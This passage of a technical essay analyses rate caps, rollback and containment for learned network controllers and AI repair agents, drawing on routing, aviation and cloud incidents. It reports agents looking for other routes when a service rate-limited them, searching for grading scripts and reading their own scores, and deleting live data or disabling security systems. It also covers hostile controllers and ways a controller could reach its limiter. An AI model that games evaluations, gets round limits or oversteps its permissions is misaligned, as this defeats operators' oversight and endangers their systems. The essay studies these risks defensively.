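When Mao and colleagues simulated larger groups of interconnected routers, one withdrawal followed by one re-announcement could keep a route out of use for up to an hour, compared with less than 30 seconds without damping. Real networks are seldom so fully connected, but Smith and Panigl cite a measurement in which one withdrawal produced 41 events a few networks away. Pei, Massey and Zhang found in simulations that damping worked as intended only on routes that kept flapping. When there were few flaps, it delayed recovery.

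The underlying mistake was to count messages instead of the events that caused them. A well-connected network has more alternative paths, so one failure produces more messages and a higher penalty. A cap on commits has the same flaw. It counts the 12 changes after a cable cut as 12 decisions, although they all respond to one event.

By 2006 routers had become powerful enough to handle the messages, and Smith and Panigl advised operators to stop using damping because "the cure has become worse than the disease". Later measurements led RIPE to recommend it again with higher thresholds. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) reports that 3% of routes caused 36% of the updates, so a router could save a good deal of work by ignoring only the worst routes. The figures below, for one week in 2010, come from *Making Route Flap Damping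 Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014).

| Penalty at which suppression starts | Routes suppressed | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 (13.16%) | 47% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 (1.32%) | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 (0.22%) | 11% |

On average, suppressing a route at the 12,000 threshold prevents about 14 times as many updates as suppressing one at 2,000. Pelsser and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They also advise manufacturers to keep the old default, because changing it could disrupt networks that rely on it.

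Many operators never changed the default. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) found in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* that at least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, mostly with the old default settings. Mosig, Bush and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2010 study with about ten times as many updates in *Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations*. The higher thresholds still worked well, but few operators seemed to use them. A badly chosen cap can outlast the problem it was meant to solve by many years, so an operator who sets one should also set a date to review it.

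Pelsser and colleagues suggest a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing any routes. Engineers could test a new cap on the 40-link network in the same way, by recording which changes it would have delayed. They could then use a simulator to estimate the harm those delays would have caused, including during past cable cuts.

### The Azure gateway incident

A pause in changes is a cap of zero, and the postponed changes still have to be made when the pause ends. Microsoft temporarily stopped operating system updates for a group of gateways in its Azure cloud. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short time. The gateways restarted and requested their configurations from a shared service in each region. An earlier change had made each request take longer to process, and the large number of slow requests overwhelmed the service. Customers in 33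 regions had trouble managing their networks from 20:30 UTC on 30 September 2026 until 02:15 the next morning.

Some ExpressRoute gateways also lost their connections to customers' own networks. Azure updates a gateway's redundant instances one after another, so that one can carry traffic while another restarts. But the health check marked each restarted instance healthy before it had recovered its configuration and routes, so the update moved on to the next instance and left some gateways with no working instance. These gateways took about 30 minutes to reconnect, using locally saved configurations.

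That half-hour wait made up much of each gateway's outage. A shorter wait would have restored the connections sooner, but gateways would have loaded old configurations more often when the central service was only briefly slow. An old configuration is usually the better choice for a gateway with no connection at all.

Microsoft detected the lost connections at 20:43 and paused further updates at 21:45. Moving traffic elsewhere helped only temporarily, and attempts to add capacity ran into other faults. The affected gateways had reconnected by 22:36, but the shared service was still overloaded. At 23:55 engineers linked the slow processing to the earlier change. They began rolling it back in one region at 01:15, checked the result, and finished the other regions an hour later.

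The service already limited incoming requests, but the limits did not protect the most important ones. A gateway with no configuration needs a response more urgently than a customer changing a setting, and a limit that treats all requests alike may reject the gateway's request. Microsoft planned to improve this protection by June 2027. It also planned two earlier changes: by October 2026, paused updates would resume in stages, and by March 2027, health checks would wait for a complete configuration.

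### How a limit on speed can cause oscillation

A speed limit can make a feedback loop unstable by delaying its corrections. Engineers have studied this most closely in aircraft, where software often limits the speed of the control surfaces to prevent damage.

Suppose a controller requests a setting that rises and falls as a sine wave with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, but the setting can move no faster than V. If the limit is low enough, the setting always moves at speed V towards the latest request and reverses only when the two meet. It traces a triangle wave that is smaller than the request and lags behind it. Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, give the lag as

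lag = arccos(K*), where K* = πV / (2Aω)

K* is the peak of the triangle wave as a fraction of A. The triangle peaks when it meets the falling request, which by then has dropped from A to A cos(lag). Setting A cos(lag) equal to K*A gives the formula.

Suppose the controller in the 40-link network calls for moving 20% of the traffic one way and then 20% the other, in a two-hour cycle. Then A is 20%, ω is π per hour and V is 30% an hour, so K* = 30/(2 × 20) = 0.75. The lag is 41 degrees of the cycle, or nearly 14 minutes.

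With too much extra lag, a feedback loop's corrections arrive so late that they add to the swings they should reduce. The amount of lag that can be added before this happens, called the phase margin, is typically about 45 degrees in a modern fighter jet, so a lag of 41 degrees would use up nearly all of it.

The lag can appear suddenly. On its first flight in 1959, the X-15 research aircraft began to pitch up and down severely just before landing, although the usual methods of analysis rate its handling as good. Its horizontal stabilizer could turn at no more than 15 degrees a second. At the frequency of the oscillation, 3.3 radians a second, a movement of 3 degrees either way needs at most 9.9 degrees a second, so the limit has no effect. A movement of 15 degrees either way produces a phase lag of 62 degrees. Tests with small disturbances can therefore miss the problem.

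Reaching the limit is not always harmful. Klyde and Mitchell describe flight tests from 1997 in which one simulated aircraft handled better with a limit of 20 degrees a second than with no limit. The pilot used short, small movements that seldom reached the limit, and the limit made the aircraft's response less abrupt.

Sweden lost two JAS 39 Gripen fighters in accidents that involved rate limiting. The first, a prototype, skidded off the runway and somersaulted on landing in February 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Prototype Jet’s Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project*). The second, flown by the same pilot, crashed during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) from SHK, Sweden's accident investigation board, the pilot was coming out of a slow turn when he briefly moved the stick fully to the right and then reversed it, but the aircraft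 rolled about 20 degrees too far. As he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly. He pushed the stick forward, and after two swings in roll and pitch the aircraft stalled. He ejected unhurt. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

SHK concluded that flaws in the control system caused both accidents. Alcalá, Gordillo and Aracil explain in *Phase compensation design for prevention of PIO due to actuator rate saturation* how a rate limit can mislead a pilot. When the aircraft responds late, the pilot may make a larger movement than necessary. This increases A, which lowers K* and lengthens the delay further. Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* reports a belief that the 1993 accident would probably not have happened if the pilot had let go of the stick or moved it more gently.

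A learned controller could make the same mistake if engineers trained it without a cap and then ran it under one. They should train and test it with the cap in force and include in its measurements the setting the system actually applied, so that it does not mistake a delayed change for one that had no effect.

The dwell-time result assumes that every configuration settles if the controller stops changing it. The Gripen needs constant correction to stay stable, so the danger of delaying its corrections does not contradict that result. Suspending the controller ends this kind of oscillation if the network settles by itself. Otherwise, a fallback controller has to take over, with a cap high enough to correct the network in time.

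After the Gripen's accidents, its manufacturer, Saab, patented a way to reduce the lag. Alcalá and colleagues designed a simpler filter that makes the control surface reverse sooner after the pilot reverses the stick. It eliminated the oscillation in a simulation of the X-15, and the surface still moved no faster than the limit. A network can reduce its lag by not queuing proposals. With a 10-minute gap between changes, a proposal behind five others would wait up to an hour and might then move traffic in a direction the controller was no longer proposing.

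### Allowing faster changes safely

The table compares two ways of speeding up the 12 changes after the cable cut.

| | Last change | Accumulated harm (percent-minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cap, one 2% move every 10 minutes | 110 minutes | 1,320 |
| Two moves merged into each commit | 50 minutes | 600 |
| Emergency allowance of 12 moves, one a minute | 11 minutes | 132 |

Merging keeps the 10-minute gap and stays within the 5% step limit, since each commit moves 4% of the traffic. BGP routers also merge changes, by waiting 30 seconds between announcements about the same route. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, shortening this wait to 5 seconds slowed recovery, because routers sent more updates and damping suppressed the routes for longer.

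If a commit that merges two moves does harm, the operator can't tell which move caused it. Merging can also hide the fact that a controller keeps reversing itself, because a move and its reversal cancel out before either reaches the network. The monitor should therefore count proposals before they are merged. For predictable failures such as cable cuts, engineers can prepare and test one merged change for each cable in advance, and exempt it from the step limit.

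An emergency allowance is a supply of changes reserved for failures. It must be separate from the normal allowance, or routine changes may already have used it up. The system should release it when the routers at both ends of a link report a lost signal, and never at the controller's request.

A false emergency lets the controller act quickly when nothing is wrong. In a 10-minute exposure window, ten bad moves of 2% would misplace 20% of the traffic and cause 110 percent-minutes of harm, about twice the normal worst case. Ten moves of 5% would misplace 50% and cause 275 percent-minutes of harm, the same as with no cap. Emergency moves should therefore stay small and only take traffic off the failed links. The limit on total distance from the reference state should still apply, and a person should renew the allowance after each use.

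Some operators exempted their most important routes from damping. *RIPE Routing-WG Recommendations for Coordinated Route-flap Damping Parameters* (Panigl, Schmitz and colleagues, 2001) has a section on these "golden networks", such as the internet's root name servers. An exemption removes the delay for the few routes where a delay would do the most damage, but it also removes the protection if one of those routes is unstable.

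The cap could also exempt changes that bring the system closer to a safe state. In 2002, BGP's standard similarly recommended applying the 30-second wait to new announcements but not to withdrawals, so that news of a failure would spread quickly. Some manufacturers delayed withdrawals anyway, which can leave routers trying paths that no longer exist. The standard's 2006 revision applies the wait to both.

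If moves back towards the reference state didn't count towards the cap, the controller in the 40-link network could make six moves away from that state each hour and reverse all six. That is 12 changes an hour, more than the 8.6 at which the dwell-time calculation guarantees stability. Returning to the reference state can also be the wrong move, for example after a cable cut, when it would send traffic back to the dead links. The exemption is therefore safest for rollbacks, which an independent monitor starts and which begin with a check of the equipment. The controller's own reversals should still count towards the cap.

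After a pause, the operator can release the postponed work in stages. If B updates are waiting and the shared service can handle c more an hour than it normally does, the release should take at least B/c hours. With 400 updates waiting and room for 20 more an hour, that is at least 20 hours. The operator has to measure c under current conditions, since a recent change may have slowed the service, as one did at Azure.

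A staged release delays security fixes on some machines and prolongs the time when old and new versions run together. It can also stall if one machine never passes its health check, so someone has to decide when to skip that machine. Customer changes on Azure Front Door were slower after its October 2025 outages, which was a similar tradeoff.

Staging matters even without an earlier pause. On 29 September 2026, the day before the gateway incident, a routine deployment in Sweden cleared a service's caches at a busy time. Microsoft reports that requests to the service behind them rose to about 20 times their normal level. Refilling the caches a few at a time would have spread out the load.

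Finally, a controller with a good record could have a larger allowance. By the same calculation as in the shadow stage of readmission, 300 harmless changes in a row give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the controller's changes are harmful. At 6 changes an hour, that takes 50 hours, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about three weeks.

A record from quiet weeks is weak evidence of how the controller will act after a cable cut, which is when it would use the extra allowance. Replayed or simulated emergencies should therefore count for more than routine changes. The record also has to separate the controller's mistakes from other people's, or the controller will lose its allowance because of faults it did not cause, much as well-connected networks were penalized under route flap damping.

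Earned changes are more useful in the emergency allowance than in the everyday rate. Raising the everyday rate above 6 an hour would put changes less than 10 minutes apart even when speed wasn't needed. The emergency allowance could start at 4 moves and grow by one for every 300 harmless changes, which would bring it to 12 after about 17 days at 6 changes an hour. A justified rollback would return it to 4. The allowance should stop growing at 12, since that is enough to handle the cable cut and each further move would increase the harm a false emergency could do.

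## When the controller or its inputs are hostile

A controller may be hostile because an attacker has taken it over or because training gave it aims the operator doesn't share. A hostile controller can choose the most damaging changes its limits allow, while a faulty one would make those changes only by chance. Automatic rollback and a cap on the rate of change still limit the damage, because neither relies on the controller's cooperation.

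### What the safeguards guarantee

If monitoring can detect the harm and rollback can reverse it, the damage D from one episode satisfies

D ≤ (b + rW) × s × h

Here b + rW is the token bucket's limit for the exposure window, s is the step limit, and h is the most harm that each unit of change can do before the rollback ends. In the 40-link network, the cap allows 2 changes of 5%, each lasting at most 10 minutes, so the bound is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 percent-minutes. This is twice the 50 calculated earlier because it counts the second change as lasting the full 10 minutes.

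The bound does not depend on the controller's goals or capability. It also holds when an attacker feeds false measurements to a sound controller, as long as the monitor uses different measurements.

The operator has to base h on the worst case, not the average. Suppose a minute's disruption to emergency calls is 20 times as harmful as the same disruption to ordinary traffic. If the controller can move emergency calls, the bound rises to 2,000 percent-minutes. Keeping those calls on routes the controller can't change brings the bound back to 100.

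The readmission rule suggested earlier locks a controller out after two rollbacks with the same cause, but a hostile controller could do harm in a different way each time. The operator should therefore also limit the total number of rollbacks. With a limit of two a week, the weekly bound is 200 percent-minutes.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails | What still limits the harm |
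|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the harm | No rollback starts, so the exposure window has no end | The limit on distance from the reference state |
| Rollback reverses the change | The harm outlasts the rollback | The cap, which limits how many such changes occur |
| The saved state is sound | Rollback restores a fault or a security hole | Older saved states and the fixed reference state |
| The controller can't reach the limiter | The number and size of changes have no limit | Separate limits in the routers |

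### Keeping the limiter out of reach

An agent can look for a way around a limit without being hostile. *RATION* (2026) includes a test of 18 tasks, with no attacker, in which an online service rejected an agent's requests as too frequent. Without a defence, the agent acted unsafely in 11.1% of runs, for example by searching the local machine for another way to finish the task. The test used one model in one agent system, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

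Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, agrees with Bilal and colleagues that something other than the agent must enforce the agent's limits, because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt. In the 40-link network, the routers should accept changes only from the verification wall, and the controller should have no router credentials.

A controller may still have indirect routes to the limiter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists several, such as taking on an administrator's role or asking a service with wider permissions to act for it. Jarmak recommends checking that forbidden actions fail under the agent's ordinary identity, and that under a temporary identity with more authority, the approved action succeeds while related destructive ones still fail. For the network, engineers could try to raise the cap using the controller's credentials, and repeat the test whenever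 permissions change.

### Small harms that add up

The step check of Lizos and colleagues lets small harmful steps add up, as the original MCAS did. If the controller moves 1% of the traffic every 10 minutes and no alarm sounds, it reaches the 30% limit on distance from the reference state after 4 hours and 50 minutes.

That limit stops the total from growing but doesn't reduce it. If 30% of the traffic stayed misplaced for a day, the harm would be 43,200 percent-minutes, or 432 times the bound for harm that monitoring detects. Reaching the limit should therefore prompt an immediate investigation.

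Some systems reset themselves on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, designed such a method for machines whose control software an attacker may have taken over completely:

1. A separate hardware timer restarts the controller, which reloads its software from read-only storage.
2. With outside connections off, a simple safety controller steadies the machine.
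3. The software calculates how long the machine would stay safe and recoverable if an attacker had full control of its motors or heaters.
4. It sets the timer to restart the controller before that time runs out, and only then lets the main controller run.

The method works because physical systems take time to reach a dangerous state. The longest safe interval was 6,235 seconds for a simulated warehouse's temperature and 1.23 seconds for a laboratory helicopter. Each restart took up to 0.39 seconds, so the helicopter's main controller was available only 51% of the time on average, compared with 99.9% for the warehouse. In the most severe test, an attack began as soon as the main controller took over in each cycle. The helicopter stayed safe but made no progress along its path.

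The proof requires that the original software is sound, that the attacker can't reach the timer, and that nobody feeds the sensors false data from outside, such as fake GPS signals. Restarting removes an intruder, but a flaw in a trained model reloads with everything else. Running a hostile model would probably resemble the most severe test, as long as the model couldn't run until the safety controller had finished. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilient physical systems, describes a variant in which several controllers take turns so that one has always restarted recently.

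Network settings can change instantly, but a rate cap slows them much as inertia slows a physical system. If the 40-link network returned to its reference state every 30 minutes, the controller could make at most 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 changes between resets. These could move up to 20% of the traffic, and that limit would hold whether or not monitoring detected any harm. Each reset would also undo useful adjustments, so this method suits only a reference state that works reasonably well all day.

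### Forced returns to an older version

A rollback can help an attacker if it restores software with a known security hole. A hostile controller could cause obvious harm to trigger the rollback, or an attacker could trigger it by sending the monitor false signs of trouble.

Software updates face a similar threat. The Update Framework is a specification for secure update systems. Its document *Security* describes rollback attacks, in which an attacker offers a computer files older than those it has already received. The framework counters these attacks by having each computer store the version number of the release information it last accepted and reject any release information with a lower number.

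The 40-link network could set a version floor, the oldest version of each program that a rollback may restore. Staff would raise the floor after installing a security fix. The floor has to apply to the software versions listed in the saved state, not to the plan's number, because a rollback reissues old settings under a new plan number.

Raising the floor can rule out every state saved before the fix. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) proposes restarting systems regularly from a state their vendor has declared secure, and notes that the restart can load a patched version instead of the original. A rollback could likewise restore the network's old traffic shares while keeping the patched software. That combination has never run before, so engineers should test it when they install the fix instead of waiting for an emergency.

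An attacker who could raise the floor far enough would block every rollback. The equivalent in The Update Framework is a fast-forward attack, in which inflated version numbers make every genuine release look old. To recover, the distributor replaces the affected signing keys, and each computer then deletes its stored version records. The keys that authorise this replacement should stay offline, and the system can require several signatures. Changes to the network's floor should also need approval from two people.

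The Update Framework also puts expiry dates on release information, so a computer can detect when an attacker is withholding updates. An expiry date on each saved state would likewise reveal that the system had stopped saving new ones.

A faulty version check may not prevent rollback. CVELogic's *No protection against rollback attacks in go-tuf* (2022) describes a fault in one implementation of The Update Framework. For most of the release information, the program compared each new version with zero instead of the version it already trusted, so the check always passed. Developers have since fixed the fault. Engineers can find such faults by trying to restore a version below the minimum allowed and checking whether the system refuses.

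### Exhausted allowances

An attacker may want to prevent changes instead of making them. If the learned controller and the staff share a token bucket, a hostile controller can use each token as it arrives and leave none for repairs, even if its own changes are harmless. False measurements could also lead a sound controller to waste its tokens.

As with the emergency allowance, the remedy is to keep allowances separate. Jarmak recommends reserving capacity for recovery, because repeated recovery attempts compete with normal work just when capacity has fallen. In the network, staff should have an allowance that the controllers can't use, and the fallback controller should have its own.

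However, if the learned controller and the fallback have separate allowances, and each can move 10% of the traffic in a window, false measurements that mislead both could cause them to move 20% in total. When control passes to the fallback, the verification wall should therefore subtract the learned controller's recent changes from the fallback's allowance. This could delay the fallback's first change by up to 10 minutes.

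A hostile controller can also use up the allowed distance from the reference state. Once it reaches the 30% limit, there is no room for a necessary change until a person approves more. Returning to the reference state restores the whole allowance, because the limit applies to distance, not the number of moves.

Rollbacks are exempt from the cap, so an attacker who can cause false alarms can force repeated rollbacks. With a 6-hour soak and 6 changes an hour, each one discards about 36 changes. The limit on total rollbacks also helps against this attack, because once the network reaches it, the fallback controller takes over until a person investigates.

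### Several controllers under one cap

Five controllers that each stay within a cap can together do as much damage as one without a cap. If each can move 5% of the traffic twice in an exposure window, together they can move 50%. The network therefore needs a shared cap on the controllers' combined changes, and a smaller limit on each controller so that none can use up the shared cap alone.

Limits are harder to enforce when agents can start other agents. Muruaga's design limits the cumulative damage each task can do. When an agent delegates work to a helper, the helper inherits both the limit and the amount already used. Muruaga proves that no helper can do more damage than the agent that delegated to it.

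The proof covers a single chain but not helpers working in parallel. If an agent with 10% of its budget left starts five helpers, and each counts only its own use from then on, together they could use 50% of the budget. All five have to share one counter, which should also persist between sessions. Muruaga's system keeps a separate record of past actions for each session, and it allowed a test attack that split its steps between two sessions.

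Changes that are safe alone can also be harmful together. Switching off one of two links may be harmless while the other works, but switching off both could disconnect a town. Muruaga's system blocks listed combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external e-mail. In the network, the verification wall could simulate each proposal together with all recent changes, whichever controller made them.

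*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested limits for such cases, from restrictions on a single process to a cap on total spending. It warns that tighter limits also reduce what an agent can do. In Muruaga's tests, agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks fell under the full set of checks, by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and 13.9 without it.

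### What containment is worth

Tallam argues that these safeguards suit untrusted controllers because they work without trust in the model. Tallam's reasoning is that a compromised agent can use only the authority it has been given. The network systems that Zhang and colleagues surveyed follow a similar principle. Language models draft changes, and separate controllers carry them out.

Muruaga's tests support this view. Instead of trying to trick a model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's run, as if the model were already compromised. The tests covered 609 combinations of task and attack:

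| Type of attack | Success without the safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

These results don't depend on the model resisting the attack. But each attack came immediately after the first legitimate step, and the attacker did not adapt to refusals. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate task. The design does not protect against a single harmful action within the agent's permissions. The proof by Abdi and colleagues is stronger because it covers everything an attacker could do with the machine's controls, but it requires a precise definition of an unsafe state.

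The opposing view is that rollback and caps only postpone harm, because a capable controller can do damage that no health signal shows. For example, a network controller could send confidential traffic over a link where an outsider can copy it. Delay and packet loss would stay normal, so no rollback would start, and a rollback could not retrieve the copies anyway. Abdi and colleagues explicitly exclude data theft from their guarantee.

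Jarmak cites evidence that good performance can hide harm. Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents 6,560 times on tasks with deliberately added risks. The agents acted unsafely in 68.0% of runs, and in 66.2% of runs they both acted unsafely and completed the task. A monitor that checked only for completion would have missed about 97% of the unsafe runs. The researchers' own checks did detect the unsafe behavior, so the result supports measuring harm separately from performance.

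A stronger optimizer may also make a previously reliable health signal less reliable. Jarmak describes a 2022 experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimized a model against a learned score while measuring its quality with a separate one. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. This result supports the concern, although both measures were artificial and the experiment did not involve a running system. Jarmak notes that limits on an agent's actions can make a flawed measure harder to exploit. A controller that can only move traffic has fewer ways to do hidden harm than one that can also run programs and send messages.

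How much a rate cap helps depends on what the operator does with the extra time. Suppose a reviewer needs 10 minutes to inspect a change and recognises half of the harmful changes they inspect. At 6 changes an hour, the reviewer can inspect every change, and the chance that three harmful changes all escape notice is 12.5%. At 60 an hour, the reviewer can inspect only one in ten, and that chance rises to 86%. At the slower rate, inspecting every change around the clock would take three people working eight-hour shifts. If reviewers can't recognise a kind of harm at all, the cap only delays it, and the operator has to remove the controller's ability to cause it.

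## Results from learned controllers in operation and in tests

Most research on the reliability of cloud systems comes from laboratories. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed 1,794 studies, of which 1,003 had abstracts detailed enough to show how researchers had tested their designs. Of these 1,003, 66.2% used prototypes or test systems, 18.0% used simulations, and 15.8% used production data or live deployments. The grading is approximate because it relied on abstracts and a language model. Balasubramanian lists dependable operation by AI agents among the main gaps in the research.

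### Controllers from before 2025

In 2018 Google let a learned controller run the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted energy use under different settings, and chose the best settings that met the operators' safety constraints. It discarded actions whose outcome it could not predict confidently. The local control system checked the settings again before applying them, and staff could return to conventional control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. In 2022 it described trials at two commercial sites, which saved about 9% and 13%.

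Energy savings measure how well a controller works, but they don't show how well its safeguards work, because the savings would look the same if the safeguards had never needed to act.

Microsoft's Azure SQL Database can add and remove indexes automatically. An index speeds up some queries but slows down changes to the data. A paper at the 2019 SIGMOD database conference describes how the service compares queries before and after each change, and reverts the change if they have become slower. Indexes suit rollback because removing a new one leaves the data untouched. The comparison can be misleading if the data or the demand also changed between the two measurements.

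Microsoft researchers also built SOL, a 2022 framework for learning agents that manage processors, power and memory on cloud servers. SOL separates the model from the code that acts on its predictions. If a prediction is late or the model fails a check, that code uses a safe default. Another check monitors the server's performance, and a clean-up function restores normal settings. The researchers tested these safeguards by feeding agents bad data and breaking their models. These tests are more direct evidence about the safeguards than energy savings are, but they cover only the failures the researchers chose.

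### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

AI agents that repair cloud services face a harder problem, because they choose from a much wider range of actions. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a team of four such agents. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The mitigation agent makes changes and the undo agent reverses them, but the two never act at the same time.

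STRATUS scores the state s of the system by its severity:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service agreements and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The designer chooses the weights. A complete crash has infinite severity. Each attempted repair is a transaction:

1. STRATUS records the starting state and its severity.
2. The mitigation agent runs up to 20 commands. STRATUS puts each change on a stack, together with the information needed to restore the affected part of the system.
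3. STRATUS measures the severity again.
4. If the severity has not risen, the changes stay. If it has risen, the undo agent works back through the stack, starting with the latest change.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A trigger that fired at the first sign of harm would have cancelled a good repair. In another example, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

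Chen and colleagues prove that the severity is never higher at the end of a transaction than at the start. Reading changes nothing, a transaction that is kept cannot have raised the severity, and undo restores the earlier state. The rule also allows no increase, however small, so small losses cannot add up as they did in the example of a drifting saved state.

The guarantee does not apply during a transaction, when customers would experience the severity of 22 or 30. It also depends on a perfect undo. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse and replaces some destructive ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is difficult when an action affects an application's own data or an outside system, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

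The severity score also has weaknesses. If alerts and disabled machines have equal weight, a repair that clears three alerts but disables two healthy machines lowers the score by 1, so the system keeps the repair. A check made immediately after the last command can miss delayed harm, such as the Azure Front Door crashes that began five minutes after the data arrived.

The limit of 20 commands keeps each transaction short enough to undo, but it does not limit the rate of change. In the 40-link network, 20 moves of 5% each could shift all the traffic before the first check.

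### What undo added

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of STRATUS, all using GPT-4o, on 13 failures in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs small cloud applications and breaks them.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

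Retries alone added one success, and undo added six more. Undo returned the system to the original fault before each retry, so STRATUS didn't also have to deal with damage from the previous attempt. If every attempt had the same 2-in-13 chance of success, STRATUS would succeed about 81% of the time within ten attempts (the first and up to nine retries). Its actual success rate was 69%, which is plausible given that some problems are harder than others.

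This is one of the few experiments that change only whether the system can undo its actions, but it is small. Nine failures were repaired with undo and three without it. Even if those three were all among the nine, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. With less overlap, the evidence is weaker.

The experiment also counts repairs but does not measure harm. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems, and at least five times on more than 30%. On a live service, each failed attempt could disturb customers before the undo finished. Undo makes each attempt safer but also encourages more attempts, and the benchmark does not measure which effect is larger.

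On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. In eight of the nine, it restarted failed programs, which worked only because the benchmark did not break them again. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting that survives a restart.

### Undo in a noisier test

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS alongside general coding agents on 90 problems, three times each. The problems included faults in hardware and operating systems as well as in applications. STRATUS, now using Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 78.5% of the failures, the best result of any agent. Claude Code, a coding agent using the same model, repaired 75.6%. Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's result, but did not test STRATUS without these features.

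They then added noise, meaning brief disturbances that clear up without help, such as an unrelated program crashing and restarting. Two disturbances started every five minutes and lasted two minutes each, so noise was present 40% to 80% of the time, depending on how much they overlapped. STRATUS's repair rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's hardly changed, at 76.3%.

The severity rule may explain part of the fall. If a disturbance starts during a good repair, the alerts increase and STRATUS undoes the repair. If a disturbance ends during a bad repair, the resulting improvement can hide the harm the repair does. Measuring severity for several minutes would reduce both errors but leave bad changes in place for longer. SREGym's results can't confirm this explanation, because every agent also tended to pursue the first anomaly it found, even when it was noise.

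In the runs without noise, STRATUS repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. It made 3.8 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. This supports the view that undo helps an agent search by trial and error, but a repair that works by luck may leave the cause of the failure in place.

SREGym includes failures that continue after their trigger has gone. In one, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times. A short processor overload then causes so many retries that they keep the system overloaded even after the original overload is removed, much as restoring DynamoDB did not clear EC2's backlog in 2025. The agents usually found the badly chosen retry settings, but none identified both those settings and the resource shortage that interacted with them.

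### What a working service can hide

A repaired service may still fail at the next restart. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, gave 18 combinations of agent and model 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks included recovering a database and removing a crashed machine from a cluster. Automatic checks then examined the result:

| What the check tested | Checks passed |
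|---|---|
| The system works now | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| The repair survives a restart or similar test | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| The agent removed leftovers from the fault and the repair | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

The three rates come from checks on different tasks, so they do not track the same repairs from one stage to the next. Only two tasks tested cleanup, and on one of them agents passed 1 of 54 checks because they almost never closed the incident record. The figures are therefore evidence of specific weaknesses rather than measures of how often agents fail in general.

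A rollback monitor that confirms a change as soon as the service works could save a configuration that fails when the equipment restarts. In the 40-link network, the test for a known good state should include a restart on the isolated copy.

In 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent damaged or destroyed evidence it needed for the repair during at least one attempt at diagnosis, for example by opening a database before copying the log of its latest changes, which can discard the log. An agent may regard such a step as reading, but the software should treat it as a change and save a copy first.

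InfraBench also includes a review of the commands in 515 recorded attempts. A language model flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as dangerous. Three deleted or wiped data, including live data on a database server, and two switched off a security system on seven machines. The other 22 searched for the tests that would grade the agent. One agent ran the grading script and read the files that held its score.

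The low number of flags does not show that the agents were safe, because the review covered only a selection of commands and logs were missing for some attempts. The review also took place after the attempts, so it could not stop any action. No one had told these agents to attack the test, so the search for grading scripts supports the earlier advice to keep a controller away from the measurements used to evaluate it.

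Sah and colleagues tested whether agents could recover when a confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but when the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. In smaller tests, the outcome depended on when the fault occurred. Faults before the server acted caused no duplicates in runs the agents could otherwise complete, but none of the recovery methods worked well when the server had made only some of the changes. An operator rehearsing a rollback should therefore interrupt the controller at several points in a commit.

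### Giving a network agent a safer interface

The commands available to an agent can matter as much as its ability to undo them. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) gave the same model different ways to configure an emulated network of about 25 devices. At one extreme, the model typed raw commands on each device. At the other, it sent a structured request for a service, and software applied the request across all the devices, checked the result and reversed the changes if the check failed.

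Between these extremes, one version restricted the commands and saved a snapshot that the agent could restore. Another also blocked specific dangerous commands. The table shows how many runs successfully added a service or made five changes to one already in use.

| Interface | Add a service | Add a service during faults | Change a live service |
|---|---|---|---|
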